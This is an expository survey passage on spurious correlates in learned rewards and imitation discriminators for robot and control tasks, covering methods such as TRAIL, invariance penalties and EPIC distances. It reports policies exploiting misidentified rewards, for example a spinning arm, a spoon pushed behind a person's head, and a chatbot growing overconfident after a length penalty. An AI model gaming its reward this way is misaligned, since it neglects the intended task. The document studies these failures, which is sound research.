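A second change addresses a problem that arises once the agent can lift the cube. Its behaviour then resembles the expert's, and the discriminator has only irrelevant details left to distinguish them. The researchers therefore ended an agent's episode early when the discriminator's score had stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. The agent's data then contain few completed lifts, so a lifted cube remains a sign of the expert.

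The table shows the best average episode reward, out of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. All four rows include early stopping, so comparing them isolates the effect of the constraint. "Altered images" means that the discriminator trained on pictures with random changes, such as to brightness, cropping and rotation. The paper reports episode rewards rather than success rates.

| Task | Constraint | Altered images | Original images |
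|---|---|---|---|
| Cube alone | No | 165 | 115 |
| Cube alone | Yes | 155 | 165 |
| Extra blocks | No | 30 | 5 |
| Extra blocks | Yes | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, the constraint raised the reward from 30 to 180, but only when combined with altered images. This is probably because a network can memorise the first ten frames of each recording as an exception, which is harder when the images keep changing.

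TRAIL also learned to lift the cube when the expert's arm looked different from the agent's, whereas GAIL made no real progress. TRAIL did better than GAIL on harder tasks, such as stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block, even without added distractions. General-purpose regularisation helped less. Spectral normalisation, one such method, limits how sharply a network's output can change, but it still failed with the extra blocks. A small discriminator on top of a fixed, randomly initialised image network did reasonably well, perhaps because it had less capacity to memorise layouts.

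TRAIL works only if the designer can supply data known to carry no task information. The authors argue that even an incomplete set of such data always helps. This claim seems too strong, since an expert who habitually starts with the gripper near the cube would put useful information into the first ten frames. The constraint also can't remove a correlate that first appears halfway through an episode.

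### When only the lighting changes

Later experiments changed the appearance of a scene but not the task. In *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024) trained a simulated robot to move using videos of an expert filmed at a different brightness. Three existing adversarial methods averaged returns of 18, 28 and 65. Two of them had trained with random brightness changes, but that wasn't enough here.

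The researchers' own method scored 895. It makes two altered copies of each short video and trains an encoder to give both copies nearly the same code. The encoder is a network that compresses images into a short code, and the discriminator receives only that code. If the alterations vary the brightness, the encoder learns to drop brightness, and the discriminator can't use it. The method requires knowing in advance what kind of difference to expect. With a general mixture of brightness, colour and geometric changes, it had difficulty solving the task efficiently.

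Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, removed appearance with a fixed formula instead. Each pixel becomes +1 if the logarithm of its brightness has risen by more than a threshold since the previous frame, −1 if it has fallen by as much, and 0 otherwise. If the whole room is $\alpha$ times brighter, then

$$\log(\alpha I_t) - \log(\alpha I_{t-1}) = \log I_t - \log I_{t-1}$$

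and the picture that reaches the discriminator stays the same. The researchers also shift one of the two frames by a pixel, so that the edges of still objects remain visible.

| Difference between expert and agent | Encoder method (2024) | Brightness changes (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 441 | 858 |
| Floor | 123 | 603 |
| "Full" mismatch | 203 | 898 |

These runs lasted 500,000 steps. In the 2024 paper, the encoder method reached 509 in its own "Full" setting after 2 million steps, so some of the gap may be a difference in learning speed. The encoder method also won one of four comparisons on simulated-hand tasks, scoring 150 to 111 on door opening when the lighting changed.

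Ramazzina and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle tasks in which appearance matters. For example, an arm that has to lift a red cube and not a blue one needs colour information. The method also probably wouldn't have prevented the memorisation that Żołna and colleagues found, because the edges of the extra blocks would still show the starting layout.

### Demonstrators who differ from one another

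A correlate can also distinguish some demonstrations from others. In *CUPID* (2025), a real robot arm pulled a book from a shelf, either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training data, each movement occurred more often with one background colour. An earlier method for filtering demonstrations used classifiers that separate failed from successful states. It seemed to attribute failures to the stacked book, but the white background caused them. The classifiers picked out a correlate even though their labels, unlike a discriminator's, recorded success.

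Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, argue that the usual practice of pooling all the experts under one label creates spurious correlations. If forty people walk to a shop along the high street and one cuts through the park, a reward learned from the pooled recordings may favour the high street itself. They instead keep the experts in separate groups and look for a reward that suits every group equally well.

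For each group $e$, let $L^e$ be the loss of the reward model on that group's data. Multiply the model's output $\varphi$ by a number $w$, and measure how quickly the loss changes as $w$ moves away from 1. Training then minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ L^e(\varphi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, L^e(w \cdot \varphi) \right\rVert^2 \right]$$

The second term is zero only if no group's fit would improve with a slightly larger or smaller $w$. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

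A small regression example shows the effect. Let the true reward be $x + u$. The model's inputs are $x$ and a distractor $z$, but not $u$. The distractor equals $u$ in group A and is unrelated noise in group B. The variables $x$, $u$ and $z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and $x$ is independent of the other two. The model is $\hat r = x + az$.

| Weight $a$ on the distractor | Squared error, group A | Squared error, group B | Total error | Total penalty |
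|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Ordinary training settles on $a = 0.5$ because it gives the lowest total error. At that weight, a larger $w$ would improve the fit for group A and a smaller one would improve it for group B, so both groups incur a penalty. With $\lambda = 10$, the totals become 6.5 and 2, and training pushes $a$ close to zero. This worsens the fit for group A, where the distractor was informative.

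In adversarial imitation, $L^e$ is the discriminator's loss on data from one group of experts and from the agent. For an older method that matches average features, Ovinnikov and colleagues prove that the penalty simplifies to the squared distance between the average features of a group's trajectories and the average features under the learned model.

The first test of the penalty used a grid world where three groups of experts took different routes to the same corner, with very unequal numbers of trajectories. Without the penalty, the learned reward followed the recorded routes and partly failed to give a usable policy. With the penalty, the reward reflected the different routes and was less tied to any one group. This comparison is based on pictures of the rewards.

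The larger test used five simulated robots. The researchers learned a reward from ten trajectories per robot, froze it, and trained a new policy on it in a simulator with altered physics. The table gives true returns after a change in body mass, for rewards learned with AIRL, an adversarial method designed to yield a reusable reward. The smoothness penalty is a standard form of regularisation that does not use the groups.

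| Robot | Expert | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2D | 3,565 | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty had the highest average in 14 of the 15 combinations of three adversarial methods and five robots. Some of the margins are small compared with the spread between runs, and smoothness alone accounts for most of the gain for Walker2D, Hopper and HalfCheetah. The penalty may therefore be partly correcting ordinary overfitting.

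The experiment is also only an indirect test of spurious correlates. The demonstrations for each robot came from a trained policy with random noise added to some actions, not from experts with different habits, and no input was a known distractor. The researchers chose $\lambda$ separately for each robot, and they name the method's sensitivity to $\lambda$ as its main limitation. Choosing $\lambda$ would be hard without access to the true reward.

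The method requires demonstrators who differ in ways that affect the correlate, and a record of each demonstration's group. If every expert worked in the same bright room, brightness would separate experts from the agent equally well in every group, and the penalty would not remove the reward's reliance on it. TRAIL could, since brightness is visible in the first frames. But TRAIL would miss a preference for one route, which the penalty can catch, because that preference shows only after the first frames.

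### Naming the relevant inputs in words

A person may also be able to state what matters. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) trained rewards for a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each of the 19 numbers in the state as relevant or irrelevant. Training then adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises any change in the predicted reward. For the earlier model $\hat r = 0.1x + 0.3z$, noise between 0 and 1 on $z$ changes the output by 0.15 on average, and the penalty disappears only when the weight on $z$ reaches zero.

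The researchers chose a penalty over deleting the inputs because deletion can't be undone if the language model marks a relevant input as irrelevant. In simulation and on a real arm, their method outperformed earlier language-based methods by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times less data. The method reduces the need for varied experts or uninformative frames, but it requires inputs that a language model can recognise by description, such as the position of a laptop rather than a single pixel in a camera image.

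## Simulated robots whose rewards rely on distractor features

Tien and colleagues trained reward models for several simulated robots on synthetic preferences, using inputs that included features the true reward ignores. The models correctly ordered about 90% or more of unseen trajectory pairs, yet most of the policies trained on them failed. The researchers then deleted, hid or added inputs and retrained the models to see what changed.

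### Tasks, inputs and training data

In all three main tasks, a robot arm has to move its tip to a target. Reacher uses the flat, two-jointed arm from the opening section. In Feeding, the arm has to bring a spoonful of food particles to a person's mouth without spilling. In Itch Scratching, it has to scratch one spot on a person's arm repeatedly with a tool.

| Task | Causal inputs | Distractors | What the distractors are |
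|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5 | 8 | Joint angles and velocities, position of the target |
| Feeding | 19 | 21 | Joint angles, position and orientation of the spoon and the head |
| Itch Scratching | 19 | 23 | Joint angles, orientation of the tool, position of the target and of the person's shoulder, elbow and wrist |

"Causal" is used loosely here to mean that the number appears somewhere in the formula. A higher value isn't necessarily better. Feeding's formula, for example, uses only the length of the offset from the mouth to the spoon.

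To make the training data, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded trajectories while replacing some of its actions with random ones. The probability of a random action was 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the trajectories range from expert to entirely random behaviour. A program then compared every pair of trajectories and labelled the one with the higher true return as better, so the labels contain no mistakes. Sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 pairs. For comparison, T-REX had learned Atari games and simulated running from at most 24 ranked trajectories, or 276 pairs.

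Each reward model was a small network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The researchers trained a policy with each one for one million steps of reinforcement learning and averaged the results over three random seeds. They also tried recordings from an agent at successive stages of its training, as in T-REX. In Reacher, these worked no better than the recordings with random actions, so the way they made the data doesn't seem to explain the failures.

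### Separating a bad reward from a failed optimiser

To check whether the reward or the reinforcement learning was at fault, Tien and colleagues trained another policy on the true reward and scored both policies with both rewards. Write $\hat\pi$ for the policy trained on the learned reward $\hat R$, and $\pi^*$ for the one trained on the true reward $R$. The learned reward is at fault if

$$R(\hat\pi) \ll R(\pi^*) \quad \text{and} \quad \hat R(\hat\pi) > \hat R(\pi^*)$$

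The second condition rules out optimiser failure as the only explanation. If the learned reward were good and the optimiser had failed to find a good policy, $\pi^*$ would score higher than $\hat\pi$ on the learned reward too. The table shows the results with 52,326 pairs. The last three columns list the figure for $\hat\pi$ first, then the one for $\pi^*$.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success rate | True return | Learned return |
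|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% / 82.7% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% / 99.0% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 277.2 / 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% / 97.0% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 16.6 / 10.3 |

All three tasks meet both conditions. The reward models for Reacher and Itch Scratching would pass any ordinary check on held-out preferences, but the policies trained on them almost never completed the task. The scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, so the figures in the last column are only comparable within a row.

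Tien and colleagues conclude that the policies do badly whatever the size of the data set. This is true of Itch Scratching, where success rose only from 0% to 0.3% to 1.3% as the data grew. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The conclusion fits Feeding less well. More data raised its success rate from 5.7% to 43.7% and then 60.3%, although the wrong policy still had the higher total under the learned reward.

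The differences between trajectories may partly explain how a model can rank 97% of pairs correctly and still be wrong about the task. Suppose each of the six levels of randomness supplies the same number of trajectories, and more randomness always means a lower return. With 120 trajectories, 84% of the pairs then join two different levels. A model that detected only how random the actions were would get all of those pairs right and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 92%. This calculation is rough, because the real returns surely overlap between levels. But it shows that high accuracy on such data requires little knowledge of feeding or scratching, since any feature that distinguishes expert movement from random movement is enough.

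### What the robots did

Tien and colleagues extended the gradient maps of Michaud and colleagues to find out what each reward model relied on. They ran one episode of the trained policy through the reward model and computed the gradient of the reward with respect to every input at every time step. The resulting map shows whether the model's sensitivity to an input changes with the situation.

They also plotted how widely each input varied over an episode, because a gradient is misleading by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gradient is 0.02 for a joint velocity that ranges over 50 units and −1 for a distance that ranges over 0.3. The velocity can then change the predicted reward by 1, and the distance by only 0.3. An input with a small gradient can therefore still determine what the policy does.

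Something similar happened in Reacher. The learned reward had a small positive gradient with respect to one joint's angular velocity, a distractor feature, and the policy spun the arm. The true reward penalizes torque, which may explain why the return with the most data was so low even though the arm reached the target slightly more often.

In Feeding, the spoon moved into the person's head and then behind it. The reward model had a nearly constant positive gradient for one component of the offset between spoon and mouth. A correct reward's gradient would turn negative once the spoon passed the mouth, because further movement increases the distance. The offset is a causal input, but the model learned the wrong relationship between it and the reward.

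Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along one axis, in metres, negative in front and positive behind. The distance term in the true reward is $-|d|$. If the spoon is always in front of the mouth in the training data, then $-|d| = d$ in every training state, and a model that outputs $d$ fits perfectly. At 30 cm in front of the mouth, both formulas give −0.3. At 30 cm behind it, the true term is still −0.3, but the model gives +0.3, which is more than the 0 it gives at the mouth.

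In the Itch Scratching task, the arm hovered around the person without scratching the itch. The reward model had large positive gradients for two components of the offset to the target and for two of the arm's seven action components, and these gradients stayed much the same throughout the episode. This suggests that the model had not learned the task, since movement and pressure should matter only at one spot.

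An early version of the work, *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), used linear reward models and found a different correlate. A linear model has one weight per input, so the researchers could read the weights instead of interpreting a map. In both assistive tasks, the force on the spoon or the tool had a large weight. Every successful demonstration involved contact with the person's mouth or arm, whereas in most failures the robot dropped the food or swung its arm through empty air. When the researchers optimised these rewards, the feeding robot pushed the spoon against the person's head and torso. The scratching robot pressed its tool against its own base, where it could register a large force without touching the person.

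The match between the gradients and the behaviour is encouraging, but, as with the saliency maps that Atrey and colleagues reviewed, confirming the explanation requires an experiment, such as changing the inputs and retraining.

### Lunar Lander and HalfCheetah

Tien and colleagues also tested two standard control tasks outside the assistive setting. One was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. A reward model trained on 52,326 pairs reached 94.3% accuracy on test pairs, but the policy trained with it had a true return of −747, compared with 179 for the policy trained on the true reward. With less data, the true returns were −5,496 and −6,272. In every case, the learned reward was higher for the policy trained on it than for the policy trained on the true reward.

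The formula helps to interpret these numbers. Each step's reward is the change in a score

$$S = -100\,(\text{distance} + \text{speed} + |\text{angle}|) + 10\,(\text{number of legs on the ground})$$

minus a small charge for using the engines. The changes add up to the last value of $S$ minus the first, much as the points in an Atari clip add up to the change in the display. A return of −6,272 therefore means that distance, speed and angle together came to roughly 60 at the end of the flight. After a good landing they are close to zero.

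Lunar Lander has nine inputs, and only the angular velocity is a distractor. Either that one input did great harm or the model combined the causal inputs wrongly. The second is quite plausible because the inputs don't include the previous state, so the model has to estimate the change in $S$ from the lander's motion and might reward the level of $S$ instead.

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, is the case where more data largely corrected the reward. As before, the figure for $\hat\pi$ comes first.

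| Training pairs | Accuracy on validation pairs | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 97.1% | 1,608 / 1,101 | 1,627 / 3,447 | 39.7% / 86.0% |
| 7,140 | 99.3% | 684 / 676 | 2,968 / 3,447 | 64.7% / 86.0% |
| 52,326 | 99.7% | 191 / 816 | 1,237 / 3,447 | 33.0% / 86.0% |

With 780 pairs, the learned reward gave the weaker policy the higher total. With 7,140, the two totals were about equal, and with 52,326 the better policy's total was more than four times the weaker one's. The policy trained on that last reward still did poorly, but this time reinforcement learning had clearly failed to find a policy that scores well on the learned reward. Tien and colleagues expect that more careful tuning would produce a good policy. They think the reward model succeeded because the task is simple, since the true reward depends essentially on forward speed, one of the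 inputs.

That explanation is reasonable, but the test can't confirm that a reward is good, because it compares the total learned reward of only two policies. This reward may rate another bad policy above $\pi^*$, which the optimiser missed but a better-tuned one might find. Accuracy can't confirm that a reward is good either, because a misidentified reward here had 97.1% accuracy, while the best reward had 99.7%.

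### Deleting the distractors

In Reacher, the policy's performance improved almost linearly as the researchers removed more of the eight distractors. This confirms what the gradient map suggested, since a reward model that doesn't receive the joint velocities can't reward spinning directly. Tien and colleagues released their code and data, including a "full" set of Reacher trajectories and a "pure" set without distractors, so others can repeat the comparison.

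The early version instead started with a few hand-made inputs that correspond to terms in the true reward, trained a linear reward model on 2,000 pairs, and then added the robot's ordinary inputs step by step. For Feeding, the hand-made inputs were the distance to the mouth, the number of food particles in the mouth and the number on the floor. With these alone, the policy succeeded 99.7% of the time. For Itch Scratching, they were the distance to the target and the force applied there, and the policy succeeded 90.7% of the time.

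Performance fell as more of the ordinary inputs were added, even though the hand-made ones were still available. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in imitation learning, where extra information made the learner worse. Penalizing the absolute size of the weights didn't prevent the drop. It also occurred with ten demonstrations that a person had produced by steering the robot, so it isn't limited to recordings of a noisy expert.

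In Feeding, however, removing the distractors did not help. Tien and colleagues explain that the main spurious correlation there involves the offset between spoon and mouth, which is a causal input and therefore remained. Even with all 21 distractors removed, the model can still reward moving the spoon past the head.

The early experiments suggest that a linear model with the plain distance as its input would have helped. It can't make this mistake, because distance is the same in front of the mouth and behind it. The offset contains more information, and the distance can be computed from it, but the model has to learn the right formula. The training data doesn't force it to if the spoon hardly ever goes behind the head. The force reading presents a similar problem. It is listed as a causal input for Feeding, so a model could still misuse it after the distractors were removed.

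### Hiding a cause

Deleting inputs also carries a risk, because someone may delete the wrong one. Tien and colleagues tested an extreme case in Feeding by hiding the food particles from the reward model. The labels still depended on the food, but the model received only information about the arm, the spoon and the person. Success fell from 97.3% to 4%. (The baseline is well above the 60.3% in the main results, so the two experiments must differ in some respect, but the drop is too large for that to change the conclusion.)

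The resulting robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but did nothing to keep the food on it. This was unavoidable, since a model can't reward what its inputs don't capture. But the missing input also made the model rely more on its remaining inputs. It put more weight on one joint angle and on two components of the action, although the true reward doesn't depend on joint angles and only penalises the overall size of the action. It also put more weight on the component of the offset that had already caused problems.

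A small calculation shows why a hidden cause has this effect. Let the true reward be $x + u$, and let $z$ be a distractor whose correlation with $u$ is $c$. All three have mean 0 and variance 1, and $x$ is independent of the other two. If the model receives all three, its best weight on $z$ is 0. If $u$ is hidden, the model can only use $x + az$, with an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u - az)^2\big] = 1 - 2ac + a^2$$

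This error is smallest at $a = c$. With a correlation of 0.6, the best weight on the distractor is 0.6 instead of 0, and using it cuts the error from 1 to 0.64. More data would only make the estimate of 0.6 more precise, because $z$ is the best available evidence about $u$, so the model isn't overfitting. The weight becomes harmful once a policy can raise $z$ without raising $u$.

The early version contains a milder example in Reacher. The reward model's only hand-made input was the distance to the target, which was relevant but not sufficient, because the true reward also penalises torque and the model couldn't take account of it. The policy's return was −18.5, whereas about −3.8 counts as good.

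### Adding a ready-made feature

Itch Scratching failed for another reason. The reward model received everything it needed to recognise a scratch, including the tool's previous position and previous force, and still didn't learn to recognise one. In simplified form, the simulator counts a scratch when

$$\lVert p - g \rVert < \rho, \qquad \lVert p - p_{\text{prev}} \rVert > \delta, \qquad f \le F_{\max}$$

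where $p$ is the point of contact, $g$ the itch, $p_{\text{prev}}$ the previous point of contact and $f$ the force. All three conditions must hold at once. Moving the tool is worth something only on the target, and pressing harder helps until it breaks the limit. A model with constant gradients can't express this, since it rewards movement or pressure by the same amount everywhere.

Tien and colleagues then added one input, "scratched", that indicates whether the robot has just made a valid scratch, and performance rose drastically. They suspect that the original model had learned correlations that involve only a few inputs and hold throughout an episode, and that these kept it from learning a rule that combines many inputs and depends on context. This fits the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, in which networks relied more on features that were easy to extract. The model could already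 have computed the new input from the others, but adding it made the relevant feature as easy to use as the spurious ones.

The added feature may not have been sufficient by itself. The paper estimates how far each policy strays from the training data, and the figures for the Itch Scratching model with "scratched" and the one without distractors are identical. The two comparisons therefore seem to use the same model, with both improvements. If so, the robot did best when the researchers removed the misleading inputs and added the useful one.

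This remedy requires much of the work that learning from preferences was meant to avoid, because a program that detects a valid scratch is already most of the reward. The same applies to counting the food particles in a person's mouth, which is easy in a simulator but difficult for a robot with a camera.

### Can deletion fix a reward model?

Across these tasks, deleting an input worked when the model relied on it but the true reward ignored it. Deletion couldn't fix the problem when the model used a causal input in the wrong form, and it did serious damage when it removed an input that causes the true reward. Without the formula for the true reward, a person or program has to judge which inputs are relevant in some other way.

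Recent work often gives that job to a language model. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests this on a simulated Jaco arm, starting from demonstrations that leave one or two features of the reward undetermined. A language model first rules out features irrelevant to the task. The system then estimates which of the remaining features the demonstrations fail to settle, and asks for new demonstrations that target them. The filter removes distractors, and the new demonstrations provide more information about the causes. But the simulated demonstrators ignored every feature except the one in question, which real people might not do. The 4% success rate in Feeding shows how much wrongly deleting an input could reduce performance. Hwang and colleagues reduced this risk in *Masked IRL* by using a penalty instead of deletion.

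When a reward model learns from camera images, the distractor may not be a separate input that can be deleted. The team that trained reward models on large and small coloured cubes also tested background colour in a simulated pushing task. The better trajectories had a blue background and the worse ones a grey background. After the researchers swapped the colours, a plain Bradley-Terry model ordered only 23.3% of the pairs correctly, and only 11.3% in a version with a wall in the way. In the cube tasks, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons of the same kind per task improved the baseline methods only marginally. These experiments extend the findings of Tien and colleagues to new robots and to images, but they do not replicate the original tasks.

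Removing one correlate can also make a policy exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found this in language models, where reward models tend to favour long answers. They subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) from the learned reward and trained a small chatbot on the result. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original level, so the penalty caused the change.

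The mechanism resembles the masking example with two correlates, in which hiding one left the model relying mostly on the other, although here the correction subtracts a penalty instead of deleting an input, and the system is a chatbot instead of a robot arm. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test data can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature or lowers the true reward. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every test example, because the difference appears only in what the newly trained policy does. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it.

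## What optimisation does to a misidentified reward

A misidentified reward does well on held-out preferences because held-out states resemble the training states. An agent trained on that reward moves away from those states as it tries variations on its behaviour and repeats whichever ones earn more predicted reward. If a distractor feature adds to that reward, the agent increases the distractor, often far beyond any value in the training data. The model's output has not been checked against labels at those values, but the higher it is, the more strongly reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards them.

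### How a small weight takes over

Even a tiny weight on the distractor can lead an agent to neglect the task. Let the true reward be $x$ and the learned reward $\hat r = x + wz$ with $w = 0.05$. In the training data, $x$ and $z$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Given two random states from this distribution, the model picks the better one 98.4% of the time. Suppose an agent can either do the task well, which gives $x = 2$ and $z = 0$, or neglect it and drive up $z$, which gives $x = 0$ and $z = 60$. The predicted reward is 2 for doing the task and 3 for neglecting it, so the agent learns to neglect it.

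The agent would do the task if $w$ were below $2/60$, or about 0.033. At that weight, the model picks the better state 98.9% of the time. The reward that leads the agent to do the task and the one that doesn't differ in accuracy by only half a percentage point. The threshold for $w$ depends on how far the agent can push $z$, which held-out pairs can't show.

Reacher's spinning arm fits this pattern. The reward model put a small weight on joint velocity, which Tien and colleagues attribute to a slight bias in the training data towards states with both high reward and high velocity. The model correctly ranked an arm that only folds up below an arm that reaches the target. But when the arm folded up and also spun, at speeds the training data didn't contain, the model ranked it far above both.

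### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing a learned reward with the true one number by number is misleading, because quite different rewards can train the same policy. For example, the best policy stays the same if every reward is doubled. It also stays the same under potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each step, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount. If $\Phi$ measures closeness to a target, shaping rewards the agent for approaching and penalises it for retreating, but over a long episode the discounted additions sum to a constant that depends only on the starting state.

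Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both changes. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The calculation has three steps:

1. Remove the shaping from each reward. With $S$ and $S'$ as randomly drawn states and $A$ as a randomly drawn action, replace $R(s,a,s')$ by $$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$
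2. Choose a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards on it.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, $D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.707 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are opposite.

Tien and colleagues used EPIC to compare reward models of different sizes. The correlations in brackets are calculated from the distances.

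| Reward model | Distance on training states | Distance on states the policy reached |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers (128 and 64 units) | 0.233 (0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
| Three hidden layers (256 units each) | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |

The larger reward model was slightly closer to the true reward on the training states, but its output had no correlation with the true reward on the states that the policy reached. Model size had a less uniform effect on the policies. In Feeding, with the most training data, performance rose steadily with model size. In Reacher, it rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest model. With little data, larger models generally did worse.

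A low EPIC distance is reassuring only if the coverage distribution includes the states that matter. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show this in a maze. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's transitions, 0.017 on random movement, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which sometimes reached the spot. A policy trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

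Their guarantee has the same limit. They prove that the loss in true return from optimising the wrong reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2\, D}{1-\gamma}$$

where $K$ must be large enough that no transition is more than $K$ times as common under either optimal policy as in the coverage distribution. If a policy spends all its time in a state that makes up one in 10,000 of the sampled transitions, $K$ is at least 10,000 and the bound is useless. If the state is missing from the sample, no value of $K$ will do.

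*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that the first step evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this kind is sound, so a small distance can't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns possible in the environment.

EPIC can still expose some faults without any optimisation. When Tien and colleagues hid the food particles from the Feeding model, its distance from the true reward on the training states was 0.684, compared with 0.165 for the model that received every input. A model fits its training data badly when it lacks an essential input, but a convenient distractor lets it fit them well. Calculating EPIC requires the true reward, so it is mainly useful in experiments.

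### Noise in the labels

The main experiments with robots used perfect labels, which people can't supply. To imitate human error, Tien and colleagues replaced each trajectory's total in the Bradley-Terry formula with

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

where $H$ is the trajectory's length, $\beta$ sets how reliably the judge picks the better trajectory, and $\gamma$ here discounts early rewards. Perfect labels correspond to an infinite $\beta$ and $\gamma = 1$. The researchers tested four kinds of noise separately:

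- A stochastic judge has $\beta = 1$, so close comparisons often come out wrong.
- A myopic judge has $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward 100 steps before the end counts for only 37% of its value.
- A judge who skips gives no label when both trajectories fall below a threshold.
- A judge who makes mistakes reverses 10% of the labels at random.

Noisy labels left the reward models' test accuracy high but made the policies much worse. The models trained on labels from the stochastic judge and from the judge who skips were at least as accurate on test pairs as the model trained on perfect labels. With noisy labels, more data seemed to make the policies worse rather than average the errors out. Noise and distractors together did more damage than either alone.

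The stochastic judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. At $\beta = 1$, a pair whose returns differ by 10 gets the wrong label about once in 22,000, so nearly all the errors fall on pairs with similar returns. Those are probably the pairs a model needs to tell the true cause from something that usually accompanies it, since almost any correlate will separate an expert policy from a random one. The judge who skips also removes useful information, because this judge gave no labels in the region a policy enters when it drifts into bad behaviour.

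EPIC distances showed the same reversal as for model size. In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training states (0.136, against 0.165 with perfect labels) but further from it on the states that policies reached (0.164, against 0.130). These differences are small, and all four distances correspond to correlations of about 0.95, which hardly accounts for a large drop in performance. EPIC averages over many transitions, so it can hide the few where the model is most wrong, and optimisation leads an agent to those transitions.

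Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimated that their human judges mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. When they added errors at that rate to synthetic labels, performance fell little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player explores a maze for rare rewards. The human judges also made systematic errors. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by letting the ball past and making an easy hit after the restart.

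### How far the policy strays

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two distributions are. If $p(y)$ is how often a state-action pair $y$ occurs in the reward model's training data and $q(y)$ how often the trained policy produces it, the divergence from $p$ to $q$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over the training data. Nobody knows $p$ or $q$ for a robot with dozens of inputs, so Tien and colleagues estimated the ratio with a discriminator trained on 50 trajectories from each source. The log-odds $\ell(y)$ of an ideal discriminator equal $\log(p/q)$, so the divergence in both directions adds up to

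$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell]$$

For two bell curves of equal width, this sum is the square of the gap between their centres, measured in standard deviations. A value of 4.7 therefore corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 standard deviations, and 45.7 to about 6.8.

| Change to the reward model | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors removed | Itch Scratching | 18.7 | 8.6 |
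| Distractors removed | Feeding | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Food hidden | Feeding | 4.7 | 45.7 |
| Noisy labels, with distractors | Feeding | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Noisy labels, without distractors | Feeding | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Noisy labels, 7,140 pairs | Reacher | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| Noisy labels, 52,326 pairs | Reacher | 7.4 | 6.7 |

Most rows support the claim that a worse reward drives the policy further from the data, but two contradict it. Removing the distractors in Feeding increased the divergence, and noise in the largest Reacher data set reduced it. Results for model size were also mixed. The larger network had a smaller divergence in one pair of Reacher runs (57.7 against 64.2) but a much larger one in another (88.9 against 22.2).

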